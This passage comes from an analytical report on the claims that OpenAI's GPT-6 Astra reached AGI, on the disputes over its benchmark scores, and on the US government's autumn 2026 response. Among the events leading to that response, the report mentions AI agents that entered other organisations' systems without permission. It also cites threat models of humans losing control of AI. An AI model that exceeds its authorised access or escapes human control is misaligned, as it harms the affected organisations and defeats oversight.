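A scientific body also cannot force a developer to hand over a system. A public agency could, if the law gave it that power, and courts could review its decisions. But a government may prefer one answer because it wants to protect a national champion or avoid paying for the measures that a finding of AGI would require. Aguilera Briones warns that moving the decision from a foreign laboratory to a domestic ministry may only change who controls it. He wants the public to be able to contest the criteria.

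Most countries could not build a full testing programme. He cites figures showing that 19 Latin American countries receive about 1.12% of global investment in AI, although they produce about 6.6% of world output. He suggests that such countries keep enough expertise to examine a definition written elsewhere, dispute how it applies to them and refuse later changes to it. This expertise would cost much less than computing power.

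If a law has to depend on whether AGI has arrived, it is probably best to divide the work of certification. A scientific body would write and run the tests, a public agency would decide whether the results meet the legal definition, and developers would have to provide access. Unlike the OpenAI–Microsoft panel, the agency should not have to wait for a company's declaration, and anyone its decision harms should be able to appeal. Each certificate would need to name the model version and the harness, since changing either can alter the result.

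This would be slow, because evaluators would have to recruit a representative sample of people, test them on every faculty and audit the questions, and developers might release a new model before they finished. That delay is tolerable if the certificate decides who receives a share of AI profits, but much less so if the worry is that a system could help someone start a pandemic. *A Definition of AGI* lists that ability separately because it could arrive before AGI does. Testing for it directly would be quicker.

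## GPT-6 Astra and the claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he thought AGI had arrived. Three days later Nvidia's Jensen Huang said the same thing more bluntly. No independent body had the authority to certify AGI, and OpenAI's contract with Microsoft no longer required a decision on whether it had arrived. Neither statement had legal consequences by itself, and the US government responded later that autumn. But both claims were about a named model that outside organisations could test.

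### What Brockman and Huang said

Brockman was more certain that AGI was arriving around this time than that Astra was the model that achieved it. He told reporters that people would one day date the creation of AGI to about this time, and added "I think it might be about this model", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) quotes a firmer statement, "For me personally, I do think we're there", but he left users to decide whether Astra met their own definition. Before the announcement, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said the model that crosses most people's threshold might be the previous one, Astra or the next one. He allowed for the same three when he shared Huang's post, according to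 Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. Because the claim covers three models, it is hard to refute, and a failure by Astra would not count against it.

He gave no definition of AGI. At the briefing, according to Siegler, he called it a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". OpenAI has published at least two definitions he could have used. The one in its Charter is about economically valuable work, and the other is "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked which humans the second definition refers to, at what tasks and with what tools. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI made no formal claim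 of AGI in its launch materials.

Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term" on the *Sources* podcast. His criticism of the term makes it awkward for the company's president to use it at a product launch, but has no bearing on what Astra can do.

Huang wrote on X that Astra was trained on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that "AGI has arrived". He congratulated OpenAI and promised that 400,000 more chips would come online next. His post, which Fox Business reproduces in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, contained no definition of AGI and no test result.

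Huang had used other standards before. In March, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when AI could start a technology business and grow it to $1 billion in value. Huang replied, "I think we've achieved AGI", and noted that Fridman had not said the company must stay that valuable, according to Fortune (2026). Fox Business reports that he and Nvidia have also defined AGI as top-tier scores on professional and standardised exams, which GPT-4 had partly met in 2023 with its bar exam result. Yet on a recent earnings call he had called the milestone senseless and said AGI had already arrived for certain tasks, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*.

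Both men's companies had money at stake. Nvidia put $30 billion into OpenAI in February and had yet to book revenue from the next 400,000 chips, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Huang was replying to a claim that Abilene, Texas, was "the birthplace of AGI", made by the head of Crusoe, which built OpenAI's data centre there. OpenAI was planning to list on the stock market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*, which cites the Financial Times. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for extreme caution and said he expected voluntary slowdowns to become common.

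### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Brockman's most striking evidence was Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, the third test in a series Chollet began. The test consists of simple two-dimensional games without instructions. A player has to explore, figure out how the game works, guess what counts as winning and plan how to win.

ARC Prize tried the games on about 500 members of the public, without selecting for skill at puzzles. Its baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, and a system scores well if it needs few actions relative to that baseline. The test therefore rewards learning from little experience, which is close to what Chollet means by intelligence. People can solve every game, though some fail to, and OpenAI estimated from records of play that the average tester scored 48%. The average may be this low partly because each level's baseline leaves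 out people who didn't finish it.

ARC Prize ran Astra in two main harnesses. The standard one keeps only the notes that the model chooses to carry forward from one move to the next. The other, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses the record when it grows too long. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the first and 99.9% with the second. (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, gives the lower figure as 66%, as Chollet did in a post, but ARC Prize's own table has 62.7%.)

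| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort is a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts. It hardly affected Astra's results with the adapter but affected them greatly with the standard harness, where Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. ARC Prize does not explain why. Perhaps a model without hidden reasoning puts more of its thinking into its notes, which the harness keeps.

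OpenAI had already argued in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that the standard harness made its models look worse than they were. After each move, the harness discarded the private reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, so Sol had to work out the game again. Sol could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, and once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the record, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

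With the adapter and at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to need fewer actions than AI even after AI could finish the games. Astra tracked each game in its own shorthand, noting where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make in what order.

### Which score is fair?

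After the launch, many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but only Sol's score came from the standard harness, which treats every developer's model alike. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains the difference and says that the outlet had made the same mistake.

ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness. Deciding what to write down is arguably part of intelligence, and a detective with no memory could still solve a case from good enough notes. Elaborate harnesses can also do much of a model's work for it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% to clearing every level in a harness that Nvidia built with its own memory and tools, so some of the credit for that result belongs to Nvidia's engineers.

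On the other hand, the human testers could remember their earlier moves, so a system that keeps its reasoning is closer to their situation. The adapter supplies no hints about the games. Its settings also match how OpenAI runs its models in its own products, and Burnell and colleagues want to test the system that people use. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* objects that rival developers cannot use the adapter, whereas The Next Web reports that it relies on documented features open to any developer. Both can be right, because anyone building on OpenAI's models can switch these features on, but another company cannot apply them to its own model.

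The harness cannot explain the whole result either. Sol had much the same help in July and scored only 38.3%, though Sol played the public games and ARC Prize scored Astra on a semi-private set.

The 99.9% score is the better measure of whether Astra can learn new games as well as people, because it comes from conditions more like those people had. The 62.7% score is better for ranking developers. Even that score is above OpenAI's estimate for the average tester, though the score and the estimate may not come from the same games. ARC Prize now plans to publish both kinds of result for future models.

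### Why a full score is not proof of AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It designs its tests to find gaps between current AI and that standard. To meet the definition, a system must be able to learn games that most people can learn, but this ability alone is not enough. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, whereas a client may change the goals of a job halfway through. ARC Prize therefore calls Astra's result a major milestone but is "not claiming that it is AGI".

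ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a full score would not be proof of AGI, so the harder tests it is already planning need not mean that it is moving the goalposts. Chollet's standard for AGI, that no tasks remain that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI, also predates Astra. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, expects Astra to fail that standard. He told Information Age he would "eat my hat" if people could not find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

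### Older tests and a list of ten tasks

In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), the AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. It noted that neither Brockman nor Huang specified a definition, test or threshold, and that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted. The Society relied on results from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, which requires a system to create something that its designers cannot explain.

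Other proposals on its list are very different from anything in OpenAI's launch results. Steve Wozniak's Coffee Test requires a machine to make coffee in an unfamiliar home. Nils Nilsson's Employment Test measures whether machines can do the jobs that people do for a living. Missing results don't count as failures, but they mean that much of the claim was untested.

The society also distinguishes Astra from a stronger OpenAI model. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. An internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. The discovery is evidence of what OpenAI can build, but not evidence that Astra could have made it.

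Astra's mathematical results are strong. It scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a test of expert-level mathematics, and helped to improve a result on the gaps between prime numbers. Marcus, in *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, warns against generalising from these results. Computers can check mathematical work automatically, and developers can cheaply generate huge amounts of it for training, but neither is true of the work in most jobs.

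Marcus prefers a broader test, which he drew up for a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they list ten tasks and agree that success at eight would be strong evidence that AI had become general.

| Whose ability it takes | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film; answer questions about a new novel; write accurate short biographies and obituaries; learn a new video game within hours |
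| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code |
| The most accomplished people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; turn published proofs into a form that a computer can check |

The deadline is the end of 2027, and the judges will be a panel that both men accept. The panel may allow about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work for each task. Ten separate specialised systems would not count. Marcus gives $2,000 to charity if AI succeeds at eight of the tasks; otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000.

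Someone who could do all the ordinary and expert tasks would score only six. To reach eight, a system must match the most accomplished people on at least two tasks, which supports Forrester's complaint that parts of the list are closer to superintelligence. But Marcus published the list in December 2024, almost two years before Astra, so he did not invent it to reject Huang's claim.

Marcus, a party to the bet, thought Astra met one or two of the ten tasks, according to Business Today. ARC-AGI-3 is relevant to the video game task, although its games are much simpler than most commercial ones. Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof is relevant to the last task, but that task requires success on 20 papers out of 20, under a clarification made after a discussion between Daniel Litt and Ernest Davis, who first framed the task. The proof itself might count as a Nobel-calibre discovery, but only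 for the stronger model.

### Where the evaluators disagree

ARC Prize saw a step change in Astra, whereas Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, saw no overall gain. On the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, Astra scored 61, the same as Sol and five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra improved on long office tasks but got worse on customer support, scientific programming, reasoning over long documents, and GDPval-AA, a test based on tasks from 44 occupations.

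These findings and OpenAI's are mostly about different things, although Live Science presents them as contradictory. A model can become much better at learning unfamiliar games without improving at customer support. The mixed results still weaken the claim that AGI has arrived, because generality means doing well on all kinds of tasks.

OpenAI reported a hallucination rate of 4.2% for Astra on its internal tests, while Artificial Analysis reported 51%, down from 92% for Sol. These figures are also less contradictory than they look, because Artificial Analysis counts only the questions a model does not answer correctly and measures how often it guesses instead of declining to answer. Astra guessed on about half of those questions.

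OpenAI made comparison harder by changing several published results after announcing the model. Forlini (2026) found that some changes improved Astra's numbers and others lowered those of Anthropic's models. The hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, described this as "benchmaxxing", or rerunning a test under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI thought it less sinister, because scores routinely shift in the hours before a launch. He suggested that companies state what changed whenever they revise a figure.

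OpenAI's draft announcement gave a score of 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, and the published version gave 99.9%. The scores differ because they are for different levels of reasoning effort, and both appear in ARC Prize's table.

### Whole jobs and economic data

To meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter, Astra would have to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The closest published evidence comes from tests of computer tasks. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests operating a computer, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while Sol scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes. Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which uses realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whole workflows. TechRepublic noted that the launch materials left out GDPval, OpenAI's own measure of economically valuable work.

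None of these tests covers a whole job. An accountant also has to notice that a client's figures look wrong, remember what they agreed last spring and take responsibility for the result. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, gave a small example of the difference in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026). He asked GPT-5.6 to move his playlists from one music service to another. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. The billion-dollar company Huang described would be better evidence of broad ability at work, but Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, called it hypothetical until one person with a model, or an AI agent alone, builds such a business.

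Official productivity statistics cover the whole economy. If AI took over more than half of all paid work and output stayed the same, output per hour would more than double. Productivity growth of a few per cent a year would therefore be strong evidence that AI had not replaced most human work.

Productivity growth would be weak evidence about whether AI *could* replace most human work, because OpenAI released Astra at first only to selected organisations, and firms take time to reorganise around a new tool. Productivity figures also don't separate the effect of AI from those of new equipment, shifts between industries and the business cycle, so even a very large rise would be hard to attribute to one model.

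Halperin instead uses real interest rates (rates after inflation), because they reflect what investors expect. By his rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of economic growth should add roughly one point to real rates, so growth of 10% a year would mean real rates near 10%. Real rates have risen by three to four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, but Astra's release added little. He also cites Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi of MIT, who found that long-term US government bond yields have on average fallen around major model releases. Investors evidently do not expect explosive growth soon. But they could be mistaken, and a system could meet most definitions of AGI without causing such growth.

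### A verdict under each definition

Long-term memory is the largest gap in the evidence. It was GPT-5's worst domain in *A Definition of AGI*. Brockman told Stratechery that it does not matter whether a system stores memories inside the model or in written notes, and that notes have worked surprisingly well. But Astra did much worse on ARC-AGI-3 when it had to rely on its notes, which is a reason for caution.

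Forrester judged that Astra was AGI but "just barely competent". The verdicts below rest on the results published for Astra.

| Way of defining AGI | Verdict on Astra | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | Yes by the loose standard of Chen and colleagues; unproven if it must match people at nearly all cognitive tasks | Results on a broad list of tasks, with the tasks and comparison group fixed in advance |
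| Economic substitution | Not shown | Performance in whole jobs without supervision, across most occupations, and what it costs |
| Levels of breadth and depth | At least "Emerging AGI"; "Competent AGI" is plausible | Percentile rankings against skilled adults over a wide range of tasks |
| Cognitive profile | Not shown, with long-term memory the main doubt | Astra's scores in all ten domains, especially long-term memory |
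| Efficiency in learning new skills | At or above the human baseline in ARC-AGI-3's games; not shown for other skills | Tests with open-ended goals, and of skills that must last for months |
| Dropping the term | No verdict | None |

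## How the US government responded in autumn 2026

Within about a month of the claims that AGI had arrived, President Donald Trump renamed the technology, signed a voluntary accord with six companies and announced a task force. He created no new legal duties for AI developers, and none of these measures required anyone to decide whether AGI existed. The government had also taken two relevant steps before September, one of them with AGI explicitly in mind.

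### The defence committee and the voluntary review

Congress told the Pentagon to prepare for AGI nine months before OpenAI released Astra. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. Section 1535 gave the secretary of defense until 1 April 2026 to establish an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, and its members include the deputy heads of the armed services. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reproduces the section's text.

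The committee must write a policy for AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including those that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". It must forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, assess whether adversaries are pursuing it and plan how to defend against their use of it. It must also work out how people would remain able to override the military's own AI. The deputy secretary must report the committee's findings to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. The committee's mandate expires at the end of 2027.

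The act does not define AGI, as Lawfare notes. The omission matters little because the committee only studies and plans. It has no authority over AI companies, and no money or legal right depends on a finding that AGI has arrived. But the drafters evidently assumed that AGI lay in the future. If Huang was right that AGI already exists, it is no longer "more advanced than any existing" system, so the duty to write a policy, read literally, would not cover it. Other duties would, including the one on adversaries.

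The second step addressed what models can do, whether or not they are AGI. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order asking developers to let the government examine certain new models for up to 30 days before giving other selected partners access. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) attributes this change in policy to models that could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The administration had earlier considered a 90-day review.

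The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the review covers, based on classified tests of their ability in cyber operations. Most definitions of AGI name no one to decide whether a model qualifies. Developers can refuse to take part in the review, and the order rules out a licensing system. According to Mondaq's summary, however, a company that refuses could face national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation, so the review may be close to mandatory in practice.

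Officials finished the framework behind the review by their 1 August deadline. But the White House would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared, so outsiders could not check how the government would decide whether a model such as Astra needed a review.

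### RAND's five problems

RAND, a research organisation that often advises the US government, offers a useful checklist for judging the response. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked a Senate subcommittee what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1% of human programmers. He set out five problems:

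1. AGI could give the first country to build it a sudden, decisive military advantage, such as a cyberattack that its opponent could not answer.
2. It could shift the balance of power more gradually, as some countries make better use of it in their economies and armed forces.
3. It could help people without expertise to make weapons of mass destruction.
4. It could act with so much autonomy that people lose control of it.
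5. The race to build it could make countries less stable and more likely to miscalculate.

Easing one of these problems can make another worse, as Mitre stressed in a talk summarised in NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). For instance, a country that hurries to be first has less time to check that it can control what it builds. Much of the argument that autumn was about this trade-off.

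### From the AGI claims to the White House lunch

Some officials were worried about AI before anyone claimed that Astra was AGI. On 2 September, the day before Astra's release, DiMolfetta (2026) reported that dozens of current and former officials surveyed put the chance of humans losing control of AI at 10% or more. Nearly half of the respondents worked or had worked for the Defense Department.

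Brockman and Huang made their claims over the following days. During the same period, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their AI agents had entered other organisations' systems without permission. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and Altman and Musk backed the idea, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. A former Anthropic employee publicly put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within ten years at 10%. Népszava's *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt*, a Hungarian report, mentions this warning and adds that the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, wanted Congress to pass AI legislation without delay.

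Trump rejected the calls for new rules. He described opposition to AI and data centres as a "SICK conspiracy" and argued that China would gain from American restrictions. On 23 September, hours before Chinese President Xi Jinping was due in the United States, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital intelligence officer, said that slowing down would be "unilateral disarmament".

On 29 September Trump hosted nearly two dozen technology executives for lunch at the White House to discuss the risks of AI. The accord and the order renaming AI both date from that day.

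### What the renaming order changes in law

Trump had proposed the new name a week earlier, in a speech to the United Nations, because he thought the word "artificial" made the technology "sound fake". MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* quotes a White House fact sheet that gives a different reason, that the old name implies mere imitation or automation of human intelligence.

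Trump's order requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints the order in full. In its opening section, Trump states that the growing capabilities of the most advanced systems "increasingly represent not merely artificial intelligence, but a new era of Super Intelligence". That sounds like a claim that something beyond AGI has arrived.

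Two sections later, the order gives a much more modest definition of "Super Intelligence", which is whatever technologies and systems section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code already defines as artificial intelligence. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)* gives the wording, which covers machine-based systems that pursue objectives set by people and "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Even a spam filter fits that description, though it is not super intelligence in the sense researchers use. Because the order simply renames an existing legal category, it contains no test of ability and needs no certifier.

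The order has little legal effect. The lawyer Jennifer Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the change is linguistic for now and leaves statutory definitions as they were. Agencies do not have to revise existing regulations, contracts or grants, and nobody can sue to enforce the order. A president cannot amend a statute by executive order, so the Pentagon's committee keeps "Artificial Intelligence" in its official name. The committee also keeps a separate definition of AI, which section 1535 borrows from a 2019 defence act.

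The new vocabulary could still cause confusion. If an agency's guidance refers to "SI" while the statute and a company's contract and policies refer to "AI", the company's lawyers would have to check whether the terms mean the same thing. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence, which would also cover spam filters if it were read using the order's definition.

A more substantial change could follow, because the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition that reflects the capabilities in the order's opening section. He had to submit the proposal to the president but did not have to publish it, and only Congress could enact it. If Congress kept the present scope, only the label would change. If it replaced the old definition with one limited to the most advanced systems, some laws that now apply to AI might stop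 covering simpler software, such as a program that ranks job applicants. The narrower definition would also need a threshold and someone to apply it, both of which definitions of AGI have often lacked.

### What the accord requires and who enforces it

The "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" is one page long. Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and Brockman for OpenAI, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The signatories therefore included both men who had announced the arrival of AGI that month. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, whose companies also sell access to AI models, attended the lunch but did not sign.

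The companies committed to four "layers of controls and audits", which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length. The text had no deadlines, but officials and the companies agreed on dates at a meeting on 3 December, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) describes.

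| Commitment | Who does the checking | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats | The company | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Have a team test those controls and fix problems | The company's own staff | 31 December 2026 |
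| Bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator | A firm working with the company | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Have an independent committee of the board oversee the work | Some of the company's directors | "Aim to" meet by 31 January 2027 |

Each company has to hire its auditor up to a month before the minimum standards take effect, so the first auditors may start work without settled criteria. An audit against a company's own standards can establish that the company does what it promised, but not that its promises are strict enough.

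Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force and no outside body enforces it. None of its four commitments requires a company to publish an audit, report a failure to the government or withhold a model that fails. The accord also does not define "frontier models", but this matters less because nobody can penalise a company for interpreting the term narrowly.

Signatories may face some indirect legal pressure. US law forbids companies to deceive consumers, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could perhaps act against a signatory that advertised audits it never held. That would punish a false statement rather than an unsafe model. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could expose them to antitrust claims. Plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits accusing AI companies of coordinating the pace of development, according to the law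 firm Crowell & Moring's analysis, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

The accord still goes beyond good intentions. The signatories promised to announce a process by 31 December, so the public can easily check whether a company misses the date. They also accepted that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. That would make it harder for them to object in principle if Congress made audits compulsory. But Crowell & Moring point out that many developers already had internal safety teams, so at least one of the four layers may have changed little.

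### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its vice chairs are FTC head Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office.

The task force has 120 days to report to Trump, so its report is due at about the start of February 2027. It will cover subjects including cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from excessive regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Under its charter, it will reportedly also consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around their models' safeguards.

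That question could lead to a binding rule, but other parts of the charter make one seem less likely. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, the task force will treat industry as the main manager of risk and recommend ways to improve the federal response using powers agencies already have. The White House can extend the task force's work or transfer it to an agency.

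At its first meeting, on 15 October, the task force chose cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability" as its main concerns. It decided to commission a report from the president's science advisers and to develop a way for laboratories to warn the government early of breaches. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reports that, according to the White House, the members did not discuss new laws or rules.

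El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* pointed out that, as of early October, nothing the White House had released gave the task force a role in enforcing the accord. Its members did help to set the accord's dates in December, which is a form of supervision, but no penalty has been announced for a company that misses a date.

### The case for self-policing and the case against it

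The administration's main reason for avoiding regulation was competition with China. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," Trump said at the signing, adding that there would probably be no second place. Clayton said "the risk of not being first is high", because the leading country is better able to deal with the dangers, including those from adversaries. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president, JD Vance, also spoke in favour of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

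Clayton's argument addresses the first of RAND's problems, a decisive advantage for whoever builds AGI first. It is weaker on loss of control, because being ahead of China does not give a developer control of its model. It also assumes that safety rules would make the United States lose its lead. A 30-day review or an annual audit might slow a company very little, while a long pause could slow it much more, so the argument is stronger against a long pause.

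Clayton's other argument was a comparison with finance, where the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which he had chaired, worked with banks and investment firms to develop ways of managing risk. But those regulators could inspect firms and punish them if the talks failed, and the task force cannot. Speed is a better argument for a voluntary accord, since the companies signed in a day, while Congress may take years to pass a law.

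Democrats in Congress doubted that the task force would achieve much. Lori Trahan said it lacked a lasting strategy authorized by Congress, and Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or only good publicity. After Huang testified to the Senate in December about his relationship with a suspected Chinese spy, Senator Elizabeth Warren cited his conduct as evidence that technology executives cannot police themselves. One executive's behaviour is weak evidence about five other companies, but it does show the risk of relying on the character of whoever is in charge.

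A stronger objection is that companies' internal controls may become less reliable just as people come to depend on them more. Nat Purser, whose institute supports compulsory audits for the leading developers, told AP that oversight becomes harder as models grow more powerful, and that it is getting harder to understand why they act as they do (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). A company that delays a release after a bad audit may also lose customers to one that doesn't, whereas a legal duty would apply to both.

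Some of the companies had asked for such a duty. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that their September warnings met political resistance in Washington. Governments do not usually decline to regulate an industry whose leaders want rules, although these leaders might have objected to the details of any particular bill.

The critics gained power on 3 November, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Lawmakers were already working on bills that would require audits or a way to shut models down, but by early December they had not agreed on a law's core provisions or on whether it should override state rules. Trump can also veto any bill they pass.

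### How much of RAND's list the response covered

| Problem | Relevant measures by December 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive military advantage | The defence committee's work on adversaries; the voluntary review of cyber abilities | Companies can decline the review |
| Gradual shift in power | The defence committee's forecasts; the task force's aim of keeping the US ahead | Little on how the wider economy would adjust |
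| Weapons in the hands of non-experts | The accord's monitoring of biological, chemical and cyber risks | Companies set their own standards |
| Loss of control | The accord's controls on unintended access; plans for early warning; the defence committee's work on human override | No new power to stop a dangerous model |
| Instability | None of the measures above commits the US to limits or talks with a rival | The language of winning a race may make this worse |

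The response was most detailed on cybersecurity and loss of control, where the public had recently seen something go wrong. It did least about instability. Trump's remark that there is no second place is close to the attitude Mitre warned about, since a government that believes this has a strong reason to take risks when it thinks it is losing.

### How far the AGI claims caused the response

The defence committee and the voluntary review both came before the AGI claims, so the claims cannot have caused them. The claims may have influenced what happened after 6 September, but the government was also under pressure in those weeks from the incidents, the executives' calls to slow down, rivalry with China and the coming election.

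The incidents had the clearest influence on the government's response. In the accord, the companies promise to ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) links this clause to the earlier disclosures about agents. The task force's plan for early warnings of breaches deals with the same kind of event. General excitement about AGI would not explain such specific commitments.

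The election probably affected the timing and the tone. The White House lunch took place five weeks before the vote, and a Quinnipiac University poll had found that 71% of people wanted stricter guardrails on AI and 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community. CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) reported that anger over data centres was shaking up the campaigns. A voluntary accord let Trump respond to these concerns without giving up his opposition to regulation. Hindustan Times describes the new name as an attempt to improve the public's view of AI, but the name was unpopular in a poll cited by Crowell & Moring, in which 53% of respondents preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9% preferred "super intelligence".

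Voters' worries are harder to identify. In an NBC exit poll, more than half said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Because the question combined the two, the result does not distinguish fear of losing control of AI from annoyance about electricity bills. It also does not show that voters thought AGI had arrived.

Pre-election politics cannot be the whole explanation, because the administration kept working on the accord after losing Congress. The December meeting may have been an attempt to show the new majority that self-policing could work. But the companies had also just found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, which was on the agenda that day, so the timing is not enough to establish the motive.

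The renaming order is the government action most plausibly influenced by the AGI claims. Trump proposed the new name 16 days after Huang's post, and his argument that the technology had outgrown the words "artificial intelligence" resembles what Huang and Brockman were saying. But the order does not mention AGI or Astra, and Trump's complaint was that "artificial" sounded fake. The resemblance may be a coincidence, though private conversations with either man could have played a part.

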